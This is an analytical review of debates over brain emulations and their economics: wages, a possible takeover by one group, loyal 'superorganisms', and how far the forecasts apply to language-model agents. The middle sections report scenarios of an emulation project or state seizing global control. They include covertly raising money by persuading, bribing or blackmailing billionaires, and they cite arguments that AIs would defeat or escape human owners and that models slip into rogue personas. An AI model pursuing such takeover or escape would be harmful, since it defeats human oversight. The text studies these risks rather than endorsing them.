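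The bioethicist James Hughes attacked the 1994 article in his book *Citizen Cyborg* as a "dismal, elitist utopia". He and Hanson then argued about it by email in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Hughes doubted that most people would trust a promise that their shares would make up for their lost wages. He wanted to tax the rich, pay everyone a basic income and limit the copying of emulations. He also suggested requiring emulations to spend at least 30% of their computing time on themselves, and he would have slowed the transition if the economy began to double every couple of weeks.

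Hanson replied that he was forecasting the outcome, not recommending it. He had assumed a lightly regulated market only as a baseline for comparing policies. He had already written in 1994 that taxing emulations was better than banning them. Computers would keep getting cheaper during a ban, so when emulations arrived, the first few could spread faster and take more of the jobs.

He also asked whom Hughes wanted to help. A million copies of one lawyer could be rich together, though each might be far poorer than any human. A human with more money than any one copy might still be unable to afford to live, because food and housing cost more than a chip. Counted per head, taxing emulations to support humans would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich. Hughes said he favoured transfers from rich to poor "regardless of their number or instantiation", but admitted he didn't know whether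 to count a clan (all the copies of one person) as one rich individual or a great many poor ones. He suggested that a legislature might need one chamber for personalities and another for bodies.

They also disagreed about whether a minimum wage could work. Hanson imagined that running an emulation costs $1 a year and the legal wage is $100 a year. An emulation who needed 10,000 workers would have to pay them $1 million a year. If he secretly copied himself instead, he would pay $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to report him. Hanson doubted that any regulation could raise wages to more than ten times the free-market level, or $10 a year in this example.

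Hughes thought cheap surveillance could change this. He broke the speed limit every day on his way to work and had received only two tickets in ten years, but a tracker in every car could catch every offence. Voters could then decide how strictly to enforce the law. Hanson argued that stopping John Smith might mean inspecting every computer able to run an emulation efficiently, in every country, because employers would move to any place without a minimum wage. Hughes agreed that this would take global governance.

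Hughes ended by praising Bostrom's proposal for a singleton that would guide competition. Hanson's forecast of many competing owners assumes no strong world government, so the competitive outcome could hardly coexist with an effective minimum wage for emulations.

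## The case that emulations would let one group dominate

Hanson expected the leading project to start selling emulations once they cost clearly less than the workers they could replace. Shulman accepted most of the steps up to that point but thought the project would do better to keep the emulations and have them design cheaper ones. He made this argument in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), a blog post published the same day as Hanson's scenario.

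The argument is that emulations would remove a limit on how fast a project can add skilled staff. A billion-dollar emulation project might employ thousands of scientists and engineers whose ability varies widely, and to go faster it has to hire and train more people or cooperate with competitors. Once running a copy of one of its own engineers costs less than hiring another, the project can run an emulation of its best engineer at high speed while it studies an unfamiliar field, then make thousands of copies of it. Expert labour is no longer scarce, and the project can grow as fast as it can get computers.

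### Shulman's equation

Shulman described this with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving emulation design. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing hardware the project has, which he treated as fixed in the short run. The efficiency level, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. It depends on s, because better designs make emulations cheaper to run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

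ds/dt = h × e(s)

A project with 1,000 units of hardware, each running five researchers, adds 5,000 researcher-years of knowledge every year.

Shulman did not say how e depends on s, and nearly everything turns on that. One simplification, which is not his, is to make e proportional to s raised to some power r. Each doubling of knowledge then multiplies the number of researchers per unit of hardware by 2^r. With a as a constant, the equation becomes ds/dt = a h s^r. Dividing by s shows that knowledge grows at a proportional rate of a h s^(r−1), so there are three cases:

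- If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as knowledge accumulates. Knowledge keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- If r equals 1, the growth rate stays constant, and knowledge doubles every ln 2 / (a h) years.
- If r is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and knowledge would become infinite after 1 / ((r−1) a h s₀^(r−1)) years, where s₀ is the starting stock. Real software would reach some physical limit first.

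Suppose a project starts with 5,000 researcher-years of knowledge and enough hardware for 5,000 emulated researchers.

| Value of r | First three doublings of knowledge | With ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 14 and 20 months | 30, 43 and 60 days |
| 1 | 8.3 months each | 25 days each |
| 2 | 6, 3 and 1.5 months, with the blow-up after a year | 18, 9 and 5 days, with the blow-up after five weeks |

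Ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times faster, because h multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation. More hardware does not change r, so growth that was slowing down still slows down.

Shulman went further, writing that steady doubling requires a very specific function e(s), which differs for each value of h, and that ten times more hardware brings "an immediate explosion of improvement in software". The claim about the function is true only for a fixed doubling time. If e is proportional to s, knowledge doubles steadily with any amount of hardware, and h only changes how long each doubling takes. The claim about an explosion is fair if it means that a year's progress takes five weeks, but wrong if it means that extra hardware can turn slowing growth into accelerating growth.

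Hardware could have that effect if the equation included something that extra computers do not speed up. Suppose a fraction d of the project's knowledge goes out of date every year, so that ds/dt = a h s^r − d s. If r equals 1, knowledge grows when a h is larger than d and shrinks when it is smaller, so ten times the hardware could turn a decline into rapid growth. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which has a similar threshold. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons that may split others, and the reaction dies out unless each split causes at least one more on average. Enrico Fermi's team reached that point in 1942 with the 57th layer of uranium and graphite, and the reaction then doubled every two minutes. Extra layers work because a smaller share of the neutrons escapes from a bigger pile, but Shulman's equation includes no comparable loss.

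Nobody knows r for emulation software, since there is no emulation to improve. The nearest evidence comes from language models, which now do part of the research on their own successors. The equation also treats all researcher-years as interchangeable. A million copies working for one day count as about 2,700 researcher-years, even though some steps can't start until others finish. Engineers also have to run an emulation for a while, on the same scarce hardware, to check that a shortcut leaves it sane.

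The amount of hardware is also uncertain. Shulman expected a national government to give the project a large share of the country's server farms. Because an emulation would cost less than a well-paid human, he thought this would allow "many millions of copies" at once. But a low cost per copy isn't enough to show that. At $100,000 a year each, five million copies would cost $500 billion a year, and the computers to run them would already have to exist. If hardware is the last obstacle, as in many of Sandberg's simulations, a billion dollars buys at most a thousand emulations when the first one works, a useful but not overwhelming addition to a staff of thousands.

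### Keeping emulations or selling them

A private firm would have to buy or borrow its computers. Shulman thought it could raise money without slowly winning over customers and regulators by having fast emulations write books, music and computer games, then selling these through an existing company's website without saying who made them. Or it could contact a few dozen billionaires anonymously, prove it had fast emulations by producing a complex original text as soon as they asked for one, and then persuade, bribe or blackmail them into lending server time.

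Hanson called the argument "a basic economic confusion". He replied that profits from emulations are ordinary wealth, and anyone with wealth can invest in research. Yudkowsky objected that the leader would get its researchers at cost while everyone else paid the market price. Hanson answered that using your own researchers has an opportunity cost, which is the money you give up by not selling their time. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $20 an hour to run and customers will pay $100. Every hour she spends in the project's own laboratory costs the project $100 in lost sales, the same amount its rivals would pay for her. Miller added that a rival expected to make a profit eventually could borrow whatever it needed.

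Shulman replied that the project couldn't sell at $100 an hour for long, because selling the technology would end its monopoly and competition would push the price down. If the project keeps its secret and spends $1 billion on research, it gets 50 million hours of engineering at $20 an hour, while rivals who have to hire humans at $100 an hour get 10 million for the same money. He also doubted that borrowing would work normally, since a firm that succeeded could become too powerful for any court to make it repay.

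The dispute therefore depends on how well the leader can keep a secret while earning money from it. Yudkowsky pointed out that many software companies sell services without releasing their source code. If an emulation project can do that, Hanson is right that using its own engineers has a real cost, but the project would still collect profits that nobody else could compete for.

### Whether governments would allow it

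Shulman thought it "absurd" to suppose that a firm could get this far without interference. Emulations would push human wages below subsistence, create a new majority of thinking beings and upset the military balance. He thought any American or Chinese president who understood this would probably nationalize the firm. He considered governments less likely to leave the technology in private hands than to let private citizens own nuclear missiles.

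He then imagined a government-run version. A leading state that controls much of the world's computing hardware builds emulations in a secret programme like the Manhattan Project. It scans only able and loyal people, tests their copies exhaustively and puts the copies in charge of military robots and surveillance. Rebellion becomes impossible, and a foreign attack would mean nuclear war, as it would today. Other copies, running thousands of times faster than people, do billions of person-years of research, and the state extends its control to the rest of the planet.

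Hanson told Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". He said emulations were not a weapon and that firms and countries would adopt them for the usual reason, to lower costs. He thought that people who expect total war tend to bring it about, and asked Shulman to consider how governments would act if they thought war unlikely. Shulman answered that he wasn't saying peace was impossible. He saw two ways to end an arms race in which one side could win everything, a treaty with inspections or trust in the motives of whichever side was ahead, and he preferred the treaty. Miller, who was more pessimistic, described a prisoner's dilemma in which the American and Chinese militaries would both prefer that neither rushed, but each would gain by rushing whatever the other did.

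Hanson said that self-interest restrains the powerful. Shulman replied that rulers usually spare outsiders because they can trade with or tax them, and that this reason disappears once outsiders' labour is worth less than the food they need. He still expected most victorious governments only to disarm everyone else.

Both forecasts depend on what officials would notice and when. If emulations get cheaper over many years, as Hanson expected when computing hardware is the last requirement to be met, governments have time to see the danger, but so do their rivals. If one laboratory suddenly makes the final breakthrough, its government might seize a real monopoly, or it might not understand what it had until others had learned the secret.

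### Who would accept deletion

The day after that exchange, Shulman argued that Hanson's peaceful market would make a takeover possible. In a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, he imagined a Google server farm running millions of copies of a programmer named Alice. A new programming language replaces the one Alice knows, and copies of Bob, who has learned the new one, offer to do the work for less. Google wants the hardware back, so all the Alices face deletion. Most other emulations can expect the same before long, because in a competitive market copies of a slightly better worker soon take over a whole occupation.

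The Alices have numbers, skill and many potential allies, so if they resist, the humans who own the hardware will probably lose it. If they accept deletion, someone has found a way to make huge numbers of emulations obey even when obeying means being deleted. Shulman concluded that anyone who could do that could also use an obedient population to build a singleton.

This dilemma has a gap. A worker who accepts the end of her contract may not be willing to conquer anyone, so a market may need much less obedience than an army of conquest would. But a dictator would need to win over only a few suitable people and could then copy them.

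Two years later, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) described how copies of such people could form superorganisms, whose members accept deletion for the group's sake. Because of their views about identity, some might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy saved last night as no worse than waking up after a party with no memory of it. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. He acknowledged that the question didn't cover copies who exist side by side. Others might resemble a soldier who would die for her country, even a hundred million times, as long as some copy lived on to continue her projects.

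A project would need only a few of these people. If one person in a million were willing, that would be about 8,000 people today, though perhaps only a handful would also be first-rate engineers.

### What a superorganism could do

A superorganism's simplest advantage is that it can always work at its best. Its managers regularly save an emulation's state and find the moment when it was most productive. For each short task, they start a copy from that moment and delete it when the task is done. Hanson later called such a copy a *spur*. Suppose an emulation that lives like a person works 8 hours a day, and its best hour is worth 1.5 ordinary ones. Copies started from the beginning of that hour could work all 24 hours, so the same hardware would produce the equivalent of 36 ordinary hours instead of 8. Shulman put the gain at "severalfold" for tasks that take less than about an hour.

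Training offers a larger gain because improvements accumulate. A superorganism could give different lessons to a million copies of one engineer, test them all, copy the best one for the next round and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulation software to mimic drugs or brain surgery. Most alterations would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but the few improvements would spread to every later copy.

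Shulman described how the same method could keep values stable. An organisation would test copies in staged situations and inspect their software until it was confident they were loyal, then save that state. Each copy would work for a short time before a fresh one replaced it, so no copy would run long enough for its loyalties to change. A government could staff its army, police and civil service this way and, in the extreme, assign a watcher to every resident.

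Competition would then spread the practice. Emulations in a crowded market earn a *subsistence wage*, which just covers their hardware, energy and support. Suppose an ordinary emulated lawyer drafts one contract an hour and can barely afford hardware at $1 an hour. A superorganism's copy that drafts 1.2 contracts an hour can pay up to $1.20 for the same hardware. If such copies bid the price above $1, the ordinary lawyer can no longer afford to run. A country that banned superorganisms would face the same pressure from abroad, especially if the most permissive economy doubled every few weeks.

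Superorganisms would also make more dangerous enemies. Shulman imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike but only by losing 90% of its own population in return. Individuals who care about their own survival would find that loss horrifying, but a superorganism would treat it as ordinary turnover. If its hardware doubled every month, it could replace the losses in a little over three months.

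He thought the same abilities could produce a more peaceful singleton. Two governments that distrust each other could staff a joint inspection team with copies from both of their superorganisms. The team would run inside a program whose code both sides could read, send only short public messages and return regularly to a saved state, so neither side could use it to steal the other's secrets. More governments could join until the inspectors covered the world. Governments would have a strong reason to join, because endless competition might push emulations to accept risky changes to their own minds until nothing of human value remained. Bostrom had similarly argued that a singleton could prevent arms races and a race into space that used up most of the resources it reached, an outcome Hanson had modelled.

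### Hanson's reply

In 2008 Hanson had answered that projects seeking profit would choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power, and that such people were unlikely to be pathologically loyal. "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" he asked. Shulman thought a chief executive would have good reason to scan close friends and relatives, because copies that held together as a cartel would earn far more. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), also disagreed with Hanson about who would be copied. He expected owners to copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves. If he is right, fights between twins tell us little about how copies would behave, although docile workers would not necessarily be loyal.

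Hanson gave a fuller answer in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He wrote that successful species and organisations share values closely only on small scales, such as within a single brain or team, and much less across a nation. He saw no sign that the benefits of sharing more would outweigh the drawbacks. A mind's values may not be stored separately, where an owner could check and copy them. If they are tangled up with everything else the mind knows, finding and removing every small change could take a great deal of work.

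A superorganism that keeps resetting its copies to one saved version will probably be worse at each job than emulations that specialised. If one copy learns tax law while another learns patent law, there may be no way to merge them into a single mind that knows both. Selecting for extreme loyalty could also make minds less agile.

Hanson thought property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of the benefits of a superorganism more easily. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not produce enough. Similarly, an emulation could agree before copying itself that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay. Finding emulations willing to accept this would take much less selection than finding ones devoted to a superorganism. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves against other clans, so applying those rights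 within a clan would take little extra effort. He conceded that copies trained together for the same work would coordinate a little better and that organisations might grow somewhat larger than today's, but he saw no reason for them to grow to the size of a civilisation.

Shulman's paper partly allowed for the problem of learning, since managers could save a new state after an emulation learned something useful, though they would then have to test its loyalty again. Whether superorganisms win depends on how the effort of retesting compares with the value of what the copies learn, and nobody can measure either without emulations. Hanson's alternative also works better inside a country than between countries, where no court can enforce a contract. There, copies that reliably share values would have an advantage that trade cannot provide.

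### From cheaper minds to smarter ones

Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could make emulations a thousand times cheaper could also upgrade them. If so, humans would soon be trying to own minds that were smarter, faster and more numerous than themselves, and he didn't believe those minds would tolerate it for more than a week.

The argument depends on where the efficiency gains come from. A programmer can write an emulator that models every transistor in an old games console, or a much faster one that models only what each instruction does. The faster version requires a better understanding of the console but no understanding of the games. Leaving out unnecessary biology, as Hanson proposed, is a gain of this kind. Further gains would require finding better ways to think, and Yudkowsky's point is strong there. *Superintelligence 18*, a set of notes for an online reading group, lists as a research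 topic whether the first emulation would need only low-level copying or an advanced understanding of how the mind works.

Emulations might also build an AI that doesn't copy the brain's design. Shulman asked Hanson whether a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, each running at a thousand times human speed and able to experiment on working emulations, really couldn't write a superhuman AI within a month. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon argued that a world of emulations is not a stable state, because if human researchers can design an AI, emulated ones can design it sooner.

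She thought this might make things safer. The United States had a lead of about four years in building the atomic bomb. If a project had enough hardware to run emulations at a thousand times human speed, a four-year lead would give the emulations 4,000 years of thinking time to design safety measures. An aggressive leader could use the same 4,000 years to prepare an attack.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that even if many powers survive the first transition to machine intelligence, a second could be large enough to give one of them a decisive advantage. A move from emulations to designed AI could be such a transition, so Hanson could be right about emulations and the world could still end up with a singleton. Bostrom also thought that emulations were less likely than AI to improve in sudden jumps, but notes on a later chapter, *Superintelligence 27: Pathways and enablers*,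 give reason to doubt that an emulation transition would be slower. An emulation missing one essential process might be useless, so its value could jump when researchers supply that process.

He considered a treaty as another route to a singleton. Competing powers could agree to avoid wars, slow risky inventions and protect digital minds from abuse, but they would struggle to make sure everyone complied. Shulman's joint inspection teams are meant to solve this problem, and they depend on computers that nobody can secretly tamper with.

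Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) also treat computer security as central in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*. They conclude that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can reliably protect their processing time. If processing time is easy to steal, a group could seize hardware for its copies, and emulations are more likely to destabilise relations between states. They also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, when processors are slower, because its impact would be more gradual. With less confidence, they suggest that it would help to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. That seems to conflict with Hanson's advice to finish the cell models early.

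They tentatively favour open research and freely available software, which would leave a leading project with fewer secrets to exploit. This advice holds only if defenders can keep their computers secure, because otherwise open software might let anyone who breaks into a data centre fill it with emulations.

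## Three views on whether the forecasts apply to language models

Hanson and Shulman disagreed about what the owners of emulations would do with them, but both assumed that the workers would be copies of particular people. Language-model agents are not such copies, so people disagree about how much of the forecasts applies to them. Some writers treat agents as equivalent to emulations. Others think the forecasts depend on minds being fully human and reveal little about anything else. A middle position is that the economics applies to any machine that can do a person's job, while the predictions about how emulations would live apply only to emulations. Hanson is the main source of arguments for caution, but he also thinks the economics would carry over.

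### Agents as emulations in all but name

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that people misjudge the future because they picture a very smart assistant who never sleeps. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he writes that the real advantage of AI workers is that they are digital, so they "can be copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved at unprecedented speed", and that it has nothing to do with raw IQ. He asks readers to imagine a company in which every worker and manager is an AI, a scenario he later adapted into the Dwarkesh Podcast's animated film *What will automated firms look like?*

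Such a company could run a thousand copies of its best negotiator the same day, as Shulman's project would with its best engineer, but without scanning anyone's brain. It could also distil the negotiator by training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate it, or train a single model on what several agents have learned. That kind of merging would go beyond what Hanson expected of emulations, because he doubted that copies trained in different specialties could be combined into one mind.

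Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2021 about "digital people", minds like ours running on computers. In a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he discussed AI systems that need not resemble people. He argued that AIs no smarter than humans could still overpower us if there were enough of them, and that the computers used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year.

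The number of copies a developer could run depends on how much computation training takes. A copy that needs 10^14 arithmetic operations a second uses about 3.2 × 10^21 in a year, so the computation used in a training run of 10^30 operations could run about 300 million copies for a year. The computation used in a run of 10^27 operations could run about 300,000. A developer that rents its computers might have spent its whole budget by the time training ends, though investors would presumably provide more money for a system that could do almost any job.

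In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that by about 2027 companies will be able to run millions of copies of a model on the computers used to train it. He thinks each copy could work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except when it has to wait for the physical world or slower software.

The most literal comparison is in a LessWrong post, *Welcome to the decade of Em* (Ozyrus, 2023), written just after AutoGPT became popular. AutoGPT is a program that prompts a language model repeatedly until it finishes a task. Ozyrus proposed replacing a marketing department with a fleet of AutoGPT "Ems" and keeping one expert to check their work. Once the expert was approving everything unchanged, another AutoGPT could take over the checking.

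AutoGPT was nowhere near reliable enough for this in 2023. Unlike an agent of that kind, a copy of an emulated marketing manager can do everything the manager does, including checking the work. If the human expert still has to check the agents' work because one item in twenty needs correcting, he keeps his job and limits the output of the whole fleet. At three minutes an item, he can check 160 items in an eight-hour day, however many agents are running.

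### Forecasts that need a human mind

Hanson wrote about emulations because he thought they were much easier to predict than other kinds of AI. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, an interview from around the book's tenth anniversary, he said there is a vast range of possible AIs, and language models could still become many different things. He said emulations are easier to predict because "we just know so many things about human brains".

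Hanson bases his social predictions on what is known about humans. He expects emulations to form clans with their own copies, return to the religious attitudes of farming societies and rank one another by speed. He thinks people drifted away from farmers' values as they got rich, so poor emulations should drift back. A language model on cheap hardware isn't poor in that sense, and a low price per token is no reason to expect it to become religious.

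Some of the economic predictions also depend on the software being a copy of a human mind. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that emulations are an all-or-nothing technology that should displace most workers within a short period, whereas he expected other software to improve gradually. His reason, given in George Mason University's 2015 research proposal *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, was that a partial emulation has little economic value, while software well below human level has a lot. For example, an emulation of half a lawyer's brain couldn't draft half a contract, but a program that only finds precedents would be worth buying even if better software were years away.

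In the proposal, Hanson treated AI built from ordinary software as a separate case that needed its own study. He proposed a three-year study of a world in which human-level AI comes from a steady accumulation of software tools and no one actor dominates. In the first year he would collect models of what software costs to write, test and adapt. In the second he would apply them to nearly human-level systems, especially to their use in writing more such software. In the third he would publish the results and compare them with the emulation scenario.

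Language models fit this scenario in that companies were selling them long before they could do a whole job. They fit badly with Hanson's assumption that the costs and benefits of new AI would resemble those of past software, in which each tool does its own job, because one training run can improve a language model at thousands of tasks.

Hanson expected brain-like software to stay better at many tasks than software written by programmers, because he thinks brains are highly integrated while programmers build from separate modules. Modular programs are smaller and quicker to build, but they "rot" faster, meaning that they become harder to change and maintain. He concluded that matching a brain at what it does best would take unrealistically large investments for a long time. Language models weaken this argument, since training adjusts the whole network together instead of assembling modules,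 and developers have invested enormous sums.

Hanson conceded one way in which people could lose most of their work quickly. Human minds run on biological hardware that hardly improves, while computers keep improving. He expected emulations to remove this handicap by moving brain software onto the same computers. Until someone emulates a brain, people have to compete with AI on worse hardware.

### What Hanson says about language models

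Hanson has consistently doubted that language models are about to replace people. *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were making news, gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI. He was "pretty sure" that it would not come within thirty years and offered to bet on it. Impressive demonstrations had persuaded him to leave graduate school for AI research in 1983, and he had since concluded that such demonstrations appear every decade. He guessed that emulations were a bit more likely than language models to reach human level first.

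He preferred to judge progress by income. Human workers bring in far more income than machines, machines more than computers, and computers more than AI, and he thought the time to worry would be when AI's share of income got high. That could be rather late, because a share that starts at 0.1% and doubles every year is still below 2% after four years but passes 50% after nine.

His later estimates varied widely. In a 2023 recap of his views, part of which appears in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected a roughly decade-long transition sometime in the next few centuries. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed full human-level AI within 60 to 90 years, and also a pause in innovation lasting several centuries. He told Info-Tech Research Group that shrinking populations will shrink the economy and slow innovation, so he now fears a longer wait for the age of emulations. He still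 gave emulations "a substantial chance" of being the first human-level AI.

In the same interview, Hanson forecast that with current AI technology, spending on software will triple and AI companies will collect 20% of it, which will be about half of their total revenue. If the world now spends $1 trillion a year on software, spending would rise to $3 trillion, and AI companies would earn $600 billion of that and about $600 billion elsewhere. Hanson expects the effect to be as big as the internet's or a bit bigger, and he thinks the economy needs an innovation of that size just to keep growing at its usual rate. He expects most people's jobs to be safe, and thinks another boom in about thirty years might produce machines that can replace people entirely.

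Hanson bases his view largely on history. Excitement about AI has surged roughly every thirty years for over a century, and each time some people thought the new machines would soon do everything. That makes only three or four earlier cases. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from so few cases, is (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of trials and s the number of successes. With four past booms and no successes, it gives a one in six chance that this boom is the last. Hanson says there is some such risk and that people should insure against it. The count of past booms also leaves out what current systems can do. Hanson said AI would do well at mathematics but that this hardly mattered because the industry is so small. An AI's success there is still evidence about its abilities.

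Hanson still expects competition to prevent anyone from winning. He pointed to Chinese models that anyone can download, and predicted that prices will fall to marginal cost (the cost of each additional use) and that investors in the leading companies will lose their money. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on training, and running an agent costs $1 an hour. At a price of $1 an hour, it never recovers the $10 billion, and at $1.50 it has to sell 20 billion hours to break even. Each new generation of models requires another training run, so if Hanson is right about prices, somebody has to keep paying for training without expecting to profit from selling the model. If nobody will, either progress slows or a few developers gain enough of a lead to charge more.

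### Economics without the sociology

Hanson is much less doubtful about what would happen if AI reached human level. He argues that a typical factory already produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. If factories could make everything needed to build and run more factories, the economy could double in that time. They can't, because factories need workers, and a human population takes decades to double.

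Suppose a $100 million factory produces $100 million worth of goods every three months. If it could produce another complete factory instead, there would be two factories after three months and sixteen after a year. Today there wouldn't be enough workers to staff the fifteen new ones. But if factories can also make the computers and robots that do the work, the workforce can grow as fast as the number of factories. Hanson concludes that the economy could then double every few months instead of every fifteen years, at least until it ran short of energy or raw materials.

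Hanson's argument requires only that human-level AI be as cheap to rent as human workers and that the economy be open, so it does not depend on where the machine minds came from. He wrote that the *nature* of the new economy would depend on the kind of AI, and that a world of emulations would contain much more of what most people value. This is the clearest statement of the view that the economic forecasts apply to other kinds of AI but the sociological ones do not.

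Hanson's insurance proposal also doesn't depend on the kind of machine. In 2023, on Overcoming Bias, he suggested defining an event, such as the share of people in the labour force falling from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. A financial firm would then split a share in a global investment fund into two parts, one that pays out if the event happens by a set date and one that pays out if it doesn't. Workers would buy the first part and investors the second. Hanson estimated that insuring a $30,000 job would cost about $300 a year if the risk is 1% a year. The prices would also show how likely buyers and sellers thought the event was. He was pretty sure most investors still considered it remote.

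The economic forecasts are harder to separate from the sociological ones than they seem, though. An emulated lawyer who can't cover her hardware costs has to stop running, so she will accept any wage above them. With a language model, the owner, not the model, sets the price, and only competition between owners pushes that price down to the running cost. Even the forecast of subsistence wages therefore depends on a different mechanism when it is applied to language models.

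### Which premises hold

Hanson's book assumes that AI other than brain emulations would be slow to arrive, which the Bayesian Investor blog called one of the book's most important assumptions. Language models have largely overturned it, but much of his reasoning could still apply to them if they share the properties of emulations that he relied on.

Whether language models have human motives is the hardest part of the comparison to judge. Jack Lindsey, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how language models think, said in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that models are trained to play a character. They can slip out of it and into other, rogue personas. An emulated person can also play a character, but she has her own personality underneath, and psychologists already know a good deal about people.

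| Premise | Does it hold for language models? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap exact copies | Yes | An owner can load the same file onto any number of suitable chips and pay only for the chips. |
| Human-level ability in every job | Not yet | Agents do some long tasks as well as experts but can't take over every part of most jobs, and physical work also requires robots. |
| Cost proportional to speed | Only over a limited range | Chips produce tokens most cheaply when they serve many users at once, so very fast answers cost more per token. |
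| Minds too complex to redesign | No | Developers retrain models and change their abilities every few months, though they understand little of how a model works inside. |
| Human motives | Partly | Models pick up human-like behaviour from human writing, but their developers choose much of the character they play. |
| Workers who can own property and borrow | No | The law does not treat a model as a person, so whoever runs it keeps the earnings and owes the debts. |
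| Training done once and shared by all copies | Yes | Every copy starts with all that the model learned in training, though it doesn't automatically learn what other copies pick up on the job. |
| No need for training compute | No | A scanned person brings her education with her, while a developer must pay for a huge amount of computation before the first copy can work. |

Two of the failures undercut arguments Hanson relied on heavily. He argued that growth would settle at a new steady rate partly because minds are hard to improve, but developers are still finding ways to improve language models. He also argued that machines sharing our institutions would respect human property, which assumes that they have property of their own to lose. Language models have none, so any restraint has to come from their training or from the people who run them.

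## Replacing workers all at once or task by task

Hanson expected emulations to displace most workers quickly, and ordinary software to take over work gradually. His reasoning depends on how much a machine's ability varies from job to job. If a machine is about as good as a person at everything, most employers will want it at around the same time, but a machine that writes excellent code and can't tell a good research idea from a bad one will replace programmers long before it replaces research directors.

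### A landscape of tasks

In the 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson pictured all the tasks in the economy as a landscape beside an ocean. The higher a task sits, the greater the advantage humans have over machines. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on high ground, and the tasks machines do best are under water. People and machines are equally good at the tasks along the shore. As machines get cheaper or smarter, the water rises and the shore moves inland.

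When the supply of one kind of work grows sharply, the people who did it lose, but many others can gain. Most tasks are complements, so doing one better raises the value of doing the others well. When factories mass-produced cars in the 1920s, saddle makers and stable hands earned less, while machinists and car designers earned more. Hanson thought the gains had outweighed the losses up to the time he wrote.

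On an even slope, each rise in the water floods another narrow strip. But the land might contain a wide plateau, where humans have about the same advantage at a huge number of tasks. The water could then rise for decades without reaching the plateau, until one more small rise covered nearly all of it. Hanson expected a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were emulations, since an emulation should be about as good as a person at most tasks.

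Brain emulations wouldn't undercut all workers at once, because wages differ. If an emulation costs the same to run in any profession, it undercuts a lawyer who charges $200 an hour before it undercuts a clerk who earns $15. Its running cost has to fall 13-fold in between, which takes seven and a half years if computer prices halve every two years. The transition would be much faster if engineers cut the running cost by several orders of magnitude soon after the first successful emulation, as Hanson expected.

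### A continuum of jobs

Hanson had already worked out the sloping case mathematically. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, arranged every type of job along a line from 0 to 1, in order of how far humans outdo computers at it. Write a(θ) for the human advantage at job θ, so that an hour of human work achieves as much as a(θ) hours of computer work. If h(θ) is the amount of human labour in the job and m(θ) the amount of computer labour, the job's contribution to output is

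f(θ) = a(θ) h(θ) + m(θ)

The plus sign means that employers can swap one kind of labour for the other, so they use whichever is cheaper. If a computer costs $5 an hour and a person does four times as much in that hour, the person keeps the job at any wage below $20 an hour. The human advantage rises along the line, so computers do every job below a single border job, b, and people do every job above it. Automation is the movement of b from 0 towards 1, with no particular date at which machine intelligence arrives.

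The border moves faster when the human advantage rises less steeply. Hanson supposed that the advantage is three times as large at the job three-quarters of the way along the line as at the job a quarter of the way along. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, computers go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years. His equations also give the time for other cases:

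T = (ln D + ln 3) / (g + p)

Here D is the ratio between the human advantages at those two jobs, g is the growth rate of output per person, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall, with both rates compounded continuously. The ln 3 comes from the share of jobs people do falling by a factor of three, from 75% to 25%.

| Ratio of human advantages (D) | Years if output per person grows 22% a year | Years if it grows 2% a year |
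|---|---|---|
| 1 (a flat plateau) | 2 | 3 |
| 3 (Hanson's example) | 4 | 6 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 22 |

Even if all tasks are equally hard to automate, computers take two or three years to take them over in this model, because the economy needs nine times as many computers per worker by the end. Every tenfold increase in D adds four to six years.

In Hanson's model, a computer can do any job at some price. A language model often fails at a task however much its owner spends, so it takes over that task from a worker only when a better version comes out. Hanson's equations can represent improving software by letting a(θ) fall over time.

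### How uneven language models are

Language models are strongest at software tasks that a computer can check. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes the usual way to measure their ability on such tasks. METR pays experienced professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. An agent's 50% *time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not the time it spends on them, since agents are typically several times faster than the experts on tasks they complete.

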